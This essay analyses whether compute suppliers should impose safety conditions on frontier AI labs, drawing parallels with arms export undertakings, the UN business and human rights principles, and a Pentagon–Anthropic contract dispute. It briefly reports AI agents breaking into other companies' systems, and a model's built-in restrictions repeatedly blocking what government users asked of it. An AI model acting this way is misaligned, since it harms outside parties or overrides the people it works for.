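# Should chip and cloud suppliers make AI labs' safety practices a condition of sale?

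## What arms suppliers ask of their buyers, and how AI labs get their compute

Companies that develop the most capable AI models need a lot of computing power, and many buy or rent much of it from other companies. Governments that let their industries sell weapons abroad usually require the buyer to promise how it will use the weapons, and often to get permission before passing them on. Could suppliers of computing power demand similar promises about safety from AI developers, and should they?

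*Compute* is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. A *compute supplier* is either a chip seller, which sells or leases AI chips for others to operate, or a cloud provider, which owns and operates the machines and rents out access to them. Its customers include the *frontier labs*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose models. A *safety condition* would be a term in a compute contract that makes supply depend on the lab's safety practices. It might require the lab to follow its own *safety framework*, the published document that sets out which model capabilities the lab treats as dangerous and what it will do when it finds them. Or it might require the lab to admit an *independent evaluator*, an outside body that tests its models or audits its practices.

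### How a government conditions an arms sale

An arms maker normally needs a licence from its own government to export, and the government uses the licence application to obtain promises from the foreign buyer. In the basic promise, the *end-use undertaking* (many governments call it an end-user certificate), the buyer states in writing who will use the goods and for what.

The UK government's *End-user and Stockist undertaking form (EUU)* is a typical example. The foreign buyer completes and signs it, and the British exporter submits it with the licence application, according to the UK government's *End-user undertaking (EUU) form guidance*. The buyer must give the address where it will use or keep the items, rather than its head office address if the two differ. It must also state whether it belongs to its country's armed or internal security forces, and describe the intended use in as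 much detail as it can. If it plans to build the items into a larger system for another party, it must name that party as the "ultimate end-user".

Then come the certifications. The buyer undertakes:

- to use the items for the purposes it has described
- to keep them away from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and from missiles that could deliver them
- not to resell them where it knows or suspects that they will serve such weapons
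- not to send them anywhere in breach of an embargo
- not to use them, or copies of them, in nuclear explosive activity or in nuclear fuel work outside international safeguards.

The British form does not generally require a buyer to get the British government's permission before passing the goods on. If the buyer wanted to give them to a neighbour under no embargo, the certifications would not oblige it to ask first, though it might have trouble reconciling the transfer with the use it had described. Other governments do require permission, through a *re-transfer consent clause*. Article 5a of the Swiss *Ordinance of 25 February 1998 on War Material* contains one, in which the government of the destination country promises not to export, sell, lend or give away the materiel, or transfer it to third parties abroad in any other way, unless the Swiss licensing authority consents.

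The American rule is older and more detailed. Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act (*Eligibility for defense services or defense articles* in the U.S. Code) governs weapons that the US government itself sells or leases. Before any sale, the buying country must agree not to transfer title or possession to anyone outside its own government, or use the weapons for any purpose other than the one for which it received them, without the President's consent. It must also agree to give them substantially the same degree of protection as the United States would. The President may not approve a transfer to a country that the United States would not supply directly. For major equipment above a set value, the President must also notify Congress, which then has 15 or 30 days to block the transfer.

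Under the same section, if a country substantially violates its agreement, the United States stops credits and cash sales, including deliveries under earlier sales, until the violation has ceased and the President has satisfactory assurances that it will not recur. Although the United States has the largest arms industry in the world, its law allows for cases where cutting off a buyer would hurt the United States too. The President can let cash sales and deliveries continue by certifying that a halt would significantly harm American security, unless Congress objects.

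Sales by private American companies work a little differently. The State Department's *DSP-83 Supporting Statement* describes a "Nontransfer and Use Certificate" for significant military equipment. The exporter and the foreign end-user both sign it, and the end-user promises not to re-export or resell the equipment without the department's written approval. When an American firm licenses production abroad, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires a clause in the contract that bars the buyer from reselling the products, "either in their original form or after being incorporated into other items", without US government approval. This is probably the arms trade's closest parallel to a compute supplier setting safety conditions, because the term is in a contract between two companies, although the government still decides whether to approve a resale.

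Exporting governments do little to check where arms are after delivery. They can ask for a delivery verification certificate, in which the importing country's authorities confirm that the goods have arrived, but finding out where the goods are two years later requires an inspection. The Swiss ordinance lets the licensing authority, the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), reserve a right to inspect on site where it sees a heightened risk of diversion. According to SECO's *Forms and templates*, buyers of finished products must accept such inspections in writing if they are outside a list of trusted countries. Buyers in listed countries, including Germany, sign a declaration without that sentence. The Swiss government counted 65 inspections in 40 states between 2012 and 2024, about five a year, and described Switzerland as one of the few countries that inspect at all.

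Five visits a year will not catch much, and the one large diversion on record seems to have happened because private recipients did not have to sign a declaration. The Swiss Times' *More caution when exporting weapons to a private company* (2024) reported on an alleged shipment of 645,000 rounds of Swiss sniper ammunition to Ukraine through a Polish company in July 2023. Article 5a requires a written declaration from foreign governments and firms acting on their behalf. The Swiss authorities began requiring one from private recipients only after this case.

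### The Gepard ammunition

A promise not to re-export arms can still bind the buyer decades later. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Germany decided to send Ukraine a number of Gepard anti-aircraft tanks. Swiss companies had supplied some of the Gepard's ammunition to the German army decades earlier, on the condition that Germany would not re-export it without Swiss approval. Switzerland refused Germany's requests to send it to Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Swiss again reject German request to re-export Swiss ammunition to Ukraine* (2022).

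In 2022, Switzerland refused three times to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. Reuters' *Swiss veto German request to re-export tank ammunition to Ukraine* (2022) reported the first refusal, in April. On 3 June the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, turned down a request for about 12,400 rounds, along with a Danish request to pass on 22 Swiss-made armoured vehicles. In October the German defence minister, Christine Lambrecht, wrote again about the 12,400 rounds. The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, replied on 3 November that nothing had changed. His department, the EAER, published his two grounds in *No approval for the transfer of Swiss war materiel to Ukraine* (2022). The law of neutrality requires Switzerland to treat the parties to a war equally, and the country's War Materiel Act rules out supplies to any state involved in an international armed conflict.

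The promise held even though the sale was decades old and the buyer was a friendly democracy. The manufacturer, Oerlikon-Bührle, had also become part of the German arms group Rheinmetall, as Swissinfo's *Swiss block German request to re-export tank ammunition to Ukraine* pointed out. Germany still kept its word, without any Swiss inspectors near its depots. Because the clause reserved the decision for Switzerland, nobody at the time of the sale had to foresee a war in Ukraine and list it as a forbidden use. Switzerland made that decision in 2022, based on the circumstances at the time.

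A supplier that wants a veto over how its goods are used later has to keep one at the time of sale. In 2010 and 2011 Switzerland sold 42 decommissioned Leopard 2 tanks back to Rheinmetall, their original manufacturer. The Swiss government's *Decisions on materiel from previous and current Armed Forces inventory* records that when the question of their further use came up twelve years later, the Swiss defence ministry confirmed that it was a matter for Rheinmetall and German export law. Switzerland had no say, even though the country and the war were the same and the weapons were heavier.

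The other contrast concerns parts, which supplier countries control less tightly when they contribute less to the finished product. On the same June day it refused the shells, the Federal Council allowed Swiss firms to go on exporting components to German and Italian arms makers, knowing that some might end up in weapons for Ukraine. SECO's notice *Ukraine* (2022) sets out the Council's practice, which was to approve such exports as long as the Swiss share of the finished product's value stayed below a threshold, 50% for those two countries. American law is similarly lenient. A country whose own weapons contain certain minor American components can transfer those components to a NATO government, or to one of five other named governments, without the President's consent, as long as it notifies Washington within 30 days afterwards.

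The refusal cost Switzerland business. In February 2023 Germany ordered 300,000 new rounds from Rheinmetall, about 24 times the batch that Switzerland had withheld. The company had long produced much of its medium-calibre ammunition in Switzerland, but for this order it built a production line at Unterlüss in northern Germany and shipped the first lot that September. Rheinmetall's *Made in Germany* (2023) describes engineers reverse-engineering the cartridge, because the old tools no longer existed, and rearranging the supply chain to keep the Swiss share as small as possible. Switzerland's refusal was not the only reason for the order, since other countries had also declined to release their stocks. Germany also did not rule out buying weapons that come with restrictions on their use. In 2025 its defence ministry told the Bundestag, in *Nutzungseinschränkungen von Material und Munition der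 Bundeswehr* (2025), that it had no general internal rule on when its purchases must be free of such restrictions.

Switzerland loosened the clause four years after enforcing it to the letter. The government used to have to demand a promise not to re-export from every government that bought finished weapons. Under the new article 18, which the Swiss Parliament passed in *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2025), it may demand one where foreign policy, neutrality or security calls for it. Voters approved the change on 29 November 2026 with 54.3% in favour, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). Parmelin, by then the country's president, welcomed it as restoring the government's room for manoeuvre and argued that Swiss arms makers cannot survive on their home market alone. The Gepard affair may not explain the vote, since parliament had been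 trying to soften the export rules for years, as ABC News' *Swiss voters on track to approve looser arms export rules* (2026) noted.

### Four ways compute reaches a lab

Training a frontier model takes data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips called AI accelerators. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of cloud providers as intermediaries for AI regulation, explains that many developers rent this compute because few can pay for it up front. Others run their own data centres, and some mix their sources. Anthropic runs its models on machines that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud providers own, and it has separate deals to lease chips, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. What a supplier can do after a lab has its compute depends heavily on how the lab got it.

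When a supplier sells chips outright, it gives up ownership and possession, and the buyer decides where the chips go, who uses them and what runs on them. The seller still has some indirect influence. It can sue if the buyer breaks a promise in the contract, withhold repairs, software updates and technical help, or refuse the next order from a customer that will soon want newer chips. Often the buyer is a cloud provider and the lab is the cloud provider's customer, roughly what the British form calls the "ultimate end-user". A chip seller that wanted promises from the lab would then have to get them through the cloud provider.

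When chips are leased rather than sold, the lessor keeps ownership while the lab, or a data-centre operator working for it, has possession. Ownership ordinarily lets the lessor refuse to renew the lease and reclaim the chips if the lessee breaks its terms. But reclaiming tens of thousands of chips takes legal work and transport, and the chips can keep running until they are removed.

A cloud provider keeps the machines its customers use. It supplies the power and network connection, administers the customer's account, and can suspend any of these. Heim and colleagues write that such providers could secure the infrastructure, keep records of who uses how much compute, verify certain facts about customers and their workloads, and enforce rules by restricting access. A provider can measure compute use from its billing data and can probably learn to tell a large training run from other work,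 but it cannot currently check whether a lab ran a particular safety test unless the lab shares its code and data.

Some AI developers get their compute in-house. Google DeepMind trains its models on its parent company's machines, and Heim and colleagues give Meta as an example of a company that provides compute mainly to itself. Such a company has complete control over the hardware, but a contractual safety condition is close to meaningless because the company cannot credibly threaten to cut itself off. Heim and colleagues want regulation to cover internal supply, so that a developer cannot avoid the rules by saying it is not a customer. A law could do that, but a contract needs a second party, so a scheme built only on contracts would bind the labs that rent compute and not those that supply their own. Google both supplies its own lab and rents machines to Anthropic, a competitor.

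### What carries over from weapons to compute

Most of the arms vocabulary has a counterpart in a compute deal.

| In an arms sale | In a compute deal |
|---|---|
| The exporting government, which grants the licence and holds the right of consent | The compute supplier |
| The foreign government that buys | The frontier lab |
| End-use undertaking | The lab's promise about who will use the compute and for what; a safety condition adds how the lab develops and releases its models |
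| Re-transfer consent clause | A ban on reselling chips, or subletting rented capacity, without the supplier's permission |
| Delivery verification | Confirmation that sold or leased chips stand in the agreed data centre; superfluous in a cloud rental |
| Inspection after delivery | Usage records, and access for an independent evaluator |
| Halt to further sales and deliveries | Refusal of new orders and, in the cloud, suspension of service |

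One row of the table is hard to fill. If anything in this trade resembles a weapon, it is arguably the trained model, and the supplier delivers only an ingredient of it. The arms trade has precedents for both including and excluding what the buyer makes from an ingredient. The American contract clause still applies when the buyer builds the product into something else, while the Swiss drop their conditions if the product falls below a certain share of the value. A compute supplier that wanted a say over the finished model would be following the American example. A clause covering only where the chips go would be much easier to write, but it would give the supplier much less to rely on.

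There are also three places where the comparison strains.

Arms buyers give their undertakings to a state. Even when the promise is in a private contract, the government holds the right of consent and can defend it through courts, customs officers and diplomats. A compute supplier would be asking on its own behalf. If the manufacturer had held the veto in the Gepard case, it would presumably have passed to Rheinmetall along with the company, and Rheinmetall would hardly have used it to stop a German delivery to Ukraine. A private right of consent can pass to a new owner in a takeover, and its holder can waive it for a better price. Parmelin could also point to a statute that prevented him from consenting, which a sales director could not do unless the supplier had bound itself in some other way.

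The promises also differ in content. An arms exporter wants to know who will have the weapon and what they will do with it, while a safety condition concerns how the customer develops its own product, including what it tests for and whether it holds back a model that fails. The nearest arms precedent is the least famous of the three American promises, the duty to guard the weapons as well as the United States would. That standard of conduct works because the seller has its own standard to measure against. Most compute suppliers have never built a frontier model, so they have no comparable standard. Breaches are also harder to recognise, because handing 12,400 shells to another army is a single event, but a lab can slide into careless development by degrees without clearly breaking its word on any one day.

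A cloud provider may have more control after a sale than an arms exporter does. Switzerland could forbid Germany to pass the shells on, but it could not take them back or stop the German army from firing them. A chip seller is in much the same position once the chips are delivered. A cloud provider, however, provides its service continuously and has the technical means to stop at any time, whatever its contract allows. Stopping interrupts any training run on its machines and takes down the models running there. But if the lab keeps a copy of a finished model elsewhere, it can run that copy on any other supplier's hardware that is large enough.

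## Deciding whether a lab's safety is the supplier's business

A cloud provider can switch off a lab's machines, but that alone does not make the lab's safety practices its business. The provider could reasonably hold that the lab is responsible for its own models, the government is responsible for the rules, and a supplier is responsible only for keeping the machines running and billing correctly.

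### What a company owes to the people its customers harm

The main authority against that view is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles create no new obligations in international law, but they set a standard of conduct for every business, whether or not the local government is doing its own job. The drafters presumably did not have AI labs in mind. Still, the standard covers potential harms as well as actual ones, and the worst harms people fear from frontier models, such as an engineered pandemic, would violate the right to life on an enormous scale.

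How much a company has to do depends on how it is involved in a harm. Principle 13 separates causing or contributing to a harm from having a *direct link* to it, where a business partner causes the harm and the company's products or services are connected with it. Principles 19 and 22 set out how the company should respond in each case. The examples in the table are illustrations for a cloud provider.

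| Involvement | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The provider leaks personal data that a lab stores on its machines | Stop or prevent the harm, and help to remedy it |
| Contributing | The provider keeps a training run going after learning that the lab skipped its safety tests, and the model later does damage | Stop contributing, use leverage to reduce the remaining harm, and help to remedy it |
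| Direct link | The provider, without any warning, rents machines to a lab whose model breaks into another company's systems | Use whatever leverage it has; no duty to provide a remedy itself |

The second example is arguable. The United Nations gives no precise test for when supplying a customer becomes contributing to harm, but it counts omissions among a company's activities. Having done nothing new is therefore a weak defense for a supplier that learns of a danger and keeps supplying.

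Suppliers can also hardly claim ignorance, because the labs themselves have described the danger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. Under Principle 14, a harm's severity depends on its scale, its scope and whether it can be put right, and an uninsurable catastrophe would be severe by all three measures. Smaller harms have already happened. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

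A compute supplier has *leverage* if it can change a customer's conduct by offering, withholding or withdrawing supply. Under Principle 19, a company with leverage should use it. A company without leverage should try to gain some, for instance by offering incentives or working with others, and if that fails it should consider ending the relationship. Before it does, it should weigh how severe the harm is, how much it depends on the partner, and whether leaving would itself hurt people. If it stays, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and accept any damage to its reputation or finances. This is demanding, and *Using Leverage in Business Relationships to Reduce Human Rights Risks*, by the non-profit Shift, points out that even dominant companies face many questions about how to use their influence well.

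If a chip seller is responsible for a lab's safety, a sceptic might ask why the power company or the data centre's landlord isn't responsible too. The United Nations lets companies with long value chains concentrate on the customers and products where the risk is greatest. Compute suppliers have less of an excuse than power companies, because they have few customers at the frontier and a cloud provider can see more of what those customers do than a power company can from a meter reading.

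Heim and colleagues go further, claiming that compute providers should have "ethical responsibilities" as well as legal obligations. They argue mostly from the providers' position, which lets them help detect and stop violations, much as airlines check passengers' identities and banks watch for illicit money. This argument is persuasive where a legislature has written the rule, as it has for airlines and banks. It gives much less support to a provider that writes its own rule, and Heim and colleagues present their scheme as a complement to regulation of AI developers. The UN principles are the better basis for a private safety condition because they don't require a government to act first.

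### Staying out of a harm, or making it smaller

A supplier may care about a lab's safety because it wants no part in any harm, or because it wants less harm to happen. People often give both reasons together, but each supports different decisions.

A supplier that wants no part in a harm is worried about *complicity*. According to the United Nations, a company aids and abets a crime under international criminal law if it knowingly gives practical help that has a substantial effect on the crime. Outside the law, people use the word more loosely, and may call a company complicit simply because it seems to profit from someone else's abuse. A supplier worried only about complicity would naturally refuse the sale, because refusing ends its part in whatever the lab does next, even if the lab then buys the same compute from a competitor.

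Switzerland's refusal to release the Gepard ammunition kept Switzerland out of the war, but Germany then had new rounds made at home. The refusal would have failed if its aim had been to keep ammunition away from Ukraine.

Safety conditions are a poor fit for a supplier concerned only with avoiding complicity, because they keep it involved and give it more information, which matters when the legal standard depends on knowledge. A provider that receives a lab's test results every quarter will know far more about the dangers than one that never asked. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the provider either not to sell or not to ask. The United Nations expects companies to investigate the risks connected with their business, so it would reject the advice not to ask. It also argues that a company that has investigated properly can more easily show that it took every reasonable step, though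 it warns that this will not automatically clear the company of liability.

For a supplier that wants to reduce harm, selling with safety conditions often looks better than refusing to sell. Suppose a lab that was refused would find equivalent compute elsewhere nine times out of ten. Refusal then removes about a tenth of the expected harm, so a condition that the lab accepts and keeps is better if it removes more than a tenth. In general, conditions are better than refusal when the share of the risk they remove is larger than the chance that refusal would leave the lab without equivalent compute.

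The calculation is crude because it leaves out the value of delay, and because a lab with a 90% chance of finding another supplier may well reject the condition too. It is also awkward for a supplier without competitors, which could remove all the risk by refusing to sell. That supplier could justify selling to a dangerous lab only by the good that the lab's models do.

A supplier that sets conditions must sometimes be willing to refuse a sale, because a lab can ignore a condition that nobody would enforce. Some conduct is also probably bad enough that a supplier should stop selling even if a competitor takes over the next day. Principle 19 allows for this by putting leverage first and keeping exit in reserve. But the case for safety conditions rests mainly on reducing harm, so a condition that doesn't change the lab's behavior has failed, even if it makes the supplier feel better.

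### Whether a safety condition is paternalistic

Labs employ many of the people who know most about their models, and they may resent a chip seller telling them how to be careful. They could call this paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as interfering with someone against their will on the ground that they will be better off or safer for it. The term covers private institutions as well as states, so it can apply to a company.

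Dworkin's definition of paternalism has three parts. The act must interfere with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person must not have consented, and whoever interferes must do so only because they think it will benefit that person. A safety condition probably meets the first part, since Dworkin counts imposing requirements among the clear cases of interference. Consent is harder to judge, because the lab signs the contract but may feel it had little choice if it cannot train its next model without the compute. The condition normally fails the third part, because its purpose is to protect people outside the lab. A slightly different definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* also counts interference that goes against a person's values, but only when it is for that person's own good, so the complaint of paternalism mostly fails under either definition.

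The charge of paternalism still partly applies, as two of Dworkin's examples help to show. A government that stops a factory from polluting the air is not being paternalistic, because it protects people who never agreed to breathe the smoke. Stopping a company from making cigarettes also restricts a manufacturer to protect others, but those others are smokers who chose the risk. Dworkin calls this *impure* paternalism, because the government overrides the smokers' choice by restricting the manufacturer.

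Most of what people want from a safety condition resembles the pollution case, because it would protect people who have not agreed to the risk, such as a company whose systems a lab's agent breaks into or someone who falls ill from a pathogen that a model helped to design. A condition about what adult users may discuss with a chatbot at their own risk would be closer to the cigarette case. A supplier that made a lab guard its trade secrets purely for the lab's sake would be plainly paternalistic. But guarding a model against theft also protects the public, so a supplier can usually defend a security requirement without claiming to know the lab's interests better than the lab does.

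John Stuart Mill allowed society to exercise power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others (*Paternalism*, a Pomona College course handout, 2012). A condition of sale that protects third parties passes this test. But the test concerns only what power may be used for, so a lab could accept it and still ask why this particular supplier should hold the power.

### The objection to private rule

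If only a few companies can supply compute on the scale that a frontier lab needs, their contract terms would work much like regulation, but these companies are unelected and have to explain themselves only to their shareholders. A government agency that sets safety rules usually has to publish them and defend them in court, while a supplier can change its terms at the next renewal. The supplier may also compete with the lab, as Google does with Anthropic. A Google safety condition that delayed an Anthropic release would help Google whether or not it made anyone safer. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that close ties between labs and cloud companies have drawn scrutiny from competition authorities, but they expect their own proposals to have a limited effect on competition because the proposals would cover only very large suppliers and customers. That may be right for public rules that apply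 to everyone above a threshold, but it does little to reassure a lab whose competitor writes its contract terms.

A supplier's safety condition will significantly change a lab's conduct only if the lab has few other places to buy. In that case, suppliers can't convincingly defend the condition by saying that every contract has terms and the lab is free to buy elsewhere. That defense works only when the lab has plenty of alternatives, because then the condition imposes nothing on it.

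Leaving safety out of the contract does not make the supplier neutral. A chip seller with more orders than chips already chooses which labs grow fastest, though nobody elected it to do so. If it may prefer the lab that pays most or signs the longest contract, it seems odd to forbid it to prefer the one that tests its models properly. A supplier may therefore take safety into account, but it does not follow that it may do so in any way it likes. Public worry about AI does not settle that question either. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, but that does not mean they wanted Nvidia or Amazon put in charge.

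### When the customer was the Pentagon

In the best-documented fight over a supplier's terms in the AI industry, the supplier was a lab. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) used Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the language. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

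The Pentagon then did much more than switch to another supplier. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government usually gives that label to companies it suspects of ties to adversarial governments.

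The Pentagon's case was about whether it could rely on the product. Anthropic builds some of its restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing military operation overseas. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three appeal judges found that this amply supported excluding Claude. They also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its opinions. In their view, the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term that the Pentagon "deemed essential".

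In a petition to the full court on 13 October, Anthropic argued that the ruling would give the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those who had shown no hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also complained that the Pentagon had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. The appeal judges had held that it was enough to give notice soon afterwards and a fair opportunity to contest the decision.

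A trial judge in California had sided with Anthropic on a parallel set of measures. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but could not use powers outside the deal to punish the company for refusing. The dispute was still open in late November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full appeal court would probably rehear the case.

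Judge Lin's distinction is useful to compute suppliers even if her ruling is overturned. A cloud provider that declines to rent machines to a lab because the lab rejects its safety condition is only refusing a sale, which either party can do. If the provider also cut off unrelated services or pressed the lab's customers to leave, it would be doing roughly what the Pentagon did to Anthropic.

By insisting on "any lawful use," the Pentagon was also in effect arguing that the law alone should limit what the military does, and that a vendor should not add its own limits. That argument has some force coming from a department that answers to an elected president and to Congress, even if Anthropic was right to refuse. A frontier lab that rejects a supplier's safety condition cannot make the same argument, because nobody elected the lab either. It can correctly say that lawmakers have so far left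 most of these decisions to labs, but that is a weaker argument.

The statute behind the exclusion concerns the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system to deny or disrupt its use. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a supplier's refusal to drop its restrictions can count as such a risk. The government might one day apply similar reasoning to a cloud provider with a contractual right to suspend a lab whose models the military uses. This is speculative, but a supplier that wants such a right should probably expect to be asked whether it poses the same risk.

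### "Every company is responsible"

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeal ruling, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. They declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Five of the companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, develop frontier models. The sixth, Nvidia, is best known for selling them chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed for it.

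Huang could quote that sentence to anyone who asks Nvidia to impose safety conditions. On this reading, Nvidia would be responsible for its chips and the labs for their models. Current politics favour this reading. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as formalising self-regulation, and Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The signatories expected their controls to give each company, its customers and the public confidence, and did not mention suppliers.

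However, a lab can be primarily responsible for its technology while its supplier has a lighter duty. The UN principles also give the heaviest duties to the company causing a harm. Similarly, a shop that sells fireworks has duties about whom it sells to, even though the person who lights them is responsible for doing so. The accord may even help a supplier that wants to act. The labs have publicly accepted four layers of controls and audits, so a supplier could write into a contract what they have already agreed to do. Amodei called the accord "a start", and Trump called it "morally binding", which leaves room for someone to make it legally binding.

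### What would make a condition more than private rule

A supplier cannot have a legislature's authority, but it can make its power less objectionable by giving up some of its freedom to decide as it likes. It can work to a public standard, treat its customers equally, and give them notice and a way to appeal.

The safety standard should be public before a lab signs the contract. Under Principle 16, companies should publish a policy, approved at the most senior level and informed by experts, that states what they expect of their business partners. It would also help if someone other than the supplier had written the standard. Holding a lab to its own published safety framework, or to a text that the whole industry has signed, removes much of the suspicion that the supplier is making up rules to suit itself. However, a lab can weaken its own framework, so borrowing a standard makes the condition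 more legitimate without necessarily making it strict.

Equal treatment means setting the same condition for every customer doing comparable work, including those that spend the most. This is hardest for a supplier with its own lab. Google, for example, could publish a commitment that Google DeepMind will meet whatever standard Google sets for Anthropic, and let the same independent evaluator check both. Otherwise, Anthropic would have good reason to see a Google safety condition as a way to hurt a competitor. The paperwork can still differ between customers, since the United Nations accepts that procedures can vary with a company's size and the severity of the harm. A university group renting a few hundred chips should not have to fill in the same forms as a frontier lab.

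Before a supplier cuts off a lab, it should tell the lab what it believes has gone wrong, allow time to answer, and let a third party decide any dispute. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. A cloud provider that gave a lab three days in the middle of a training run would encourage it to accept any terms and dispute them later. Principle 31 lists what a fair complaints procedure needs, including a known timetable for each stage, access to information and expertise for both sides, and safeguards against either party interfering with the outcome. An arbitrator chosen in advance by both companies could meet most of these requirements.

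Emergencies need an exception, because a provider cannot wait a month for a hearing while a model on its machines is attacking other people's systems. Much can depend on such an exception. American law lets an agency delay notice for an urgent national security interest, and in the Anthropic dispute the company and the appeal judges disagreed about whether the Pentagon had done enough. A supplier could reduce the temptation to call everything urgent by adopting rules that let it suspend service before a hearing only for harm already under way, and that require an outside decision within days.

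The United Nations wrote its criteria for people harmed by a business rather than for its customers. A hospital or bank that finds a lab's agent in its network may know about the failure before the cloud provider does. If the provider's condition exists to protect such outsiders, they too should be able to report a breach and be told what the provider did about it.

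## Judging whether the supplier has enough leverage

A supplier with good reason to care about a lab's safety practices may still be unable to change them. If the lab would lose little by going elsewhere, it can reject the safety condition, or sign it and ignore it. How much it would lose depends mostly on the supplier's share of its compute and how long it would need to replace that share. An existing contract can also weaken the supplier's leverage, because a supplier that has promised years of capacity can't simply threaten to withhold it.

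### What a cut-off costs the lab

Suppose a lab earns $40 billion a year, in proportion to the compute it has. It gets 30% of that compute from one supplier and would need six months to replace it. A cut-off would then cost the lab

$40 billion × 0.30 × 0.5 years = $6 billion.

Suppose also that meeting the supplier's safety condition costs $1 billion in extra testing and delayed releases. A lab that cares only about money will comply if it thinks the chance that the supplier carries out its threat is above one in six, because its expected loss from a $6 billion cut-off would then exceed $1 billion. In general, the lab complies when it puts the chance of a cut-off above C / (R × s × t), where C is the cost of complying, R is the lab's yearly revenue, s is the supplier's share of its compute, and t is the time in years needed to replace that compute.

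| Time to replace the supplier | Lab's loss from a cut-off | Lab complies if it puts the chance of a cut-off above |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | $6 billion | 17% |
| Three months | $3 billion | 33% |
| One month | $1 billion | Never, since even a certain cut-off costs no more than complying |

The supplier has the same 30% share in every row, so a large share alone does not give it leverage. A supplier in the bottom row could still get the lab to accept a less demanding condition. If the condition cost the lab $100 million instead of $1 billion, the lab would comply at any chance above 10%.

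The example probably overstates the lab's loss, because a lab that loses machines may also stop paying for them. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the lab in the example would save about $3.5 billion of its $6 billion, and it would comply only if it put the chance of a cut-off above roughly 40%. But the formula also leaves out losses from an interrupted training run and from customers who leave and don't come back. Amodei has said that a capacity shortage could send customers to competitors (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). For a lab racing to release its next model, a six-month delay could easily cost more than six months' revenue from the missing machines.

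### Who supplies OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the market for rented frontier compute. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tallies signed contracts and puts OpenAI's commitments at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. The next largest buyer, Microsoft, has committed $70.9 billion. The table combines this tally with figures from Anthropic's prospectus that Sean and Zinner report in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

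| Supplier | Committed by OpenAI | Committed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about $300 billion | none listed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | at least $44.9 billion |
| Amazon | about $138 billion | at least $110.0 billion |
| Google | none listed | at least $121.3 billion |
| SpaceX | none listed | up to $120.5 billion |

OpenAI depends on fewer suppliers. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon account for about 94% of its commitments, and Oracle alone for about 41%. These are sums promised over many years, so they are only a rough guide to who runs OpenAI's models today. Oracle is already a supplier, though. In a November 2026 statement, it said that OpenAI's Astra-6 model was trained at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas.

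Anthropic has spread its business more widely, and its largest guaranteed minimum, with Google, is about 18% of its total in the tally. It has also spent years building software that distributes its work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). This shortens the replacement time in the formula, because Anthropic can move at least some work to whichever chips are available. The company is also leasing chips for data centres that only it will use, partly to depend less on suppliers that compete with it.

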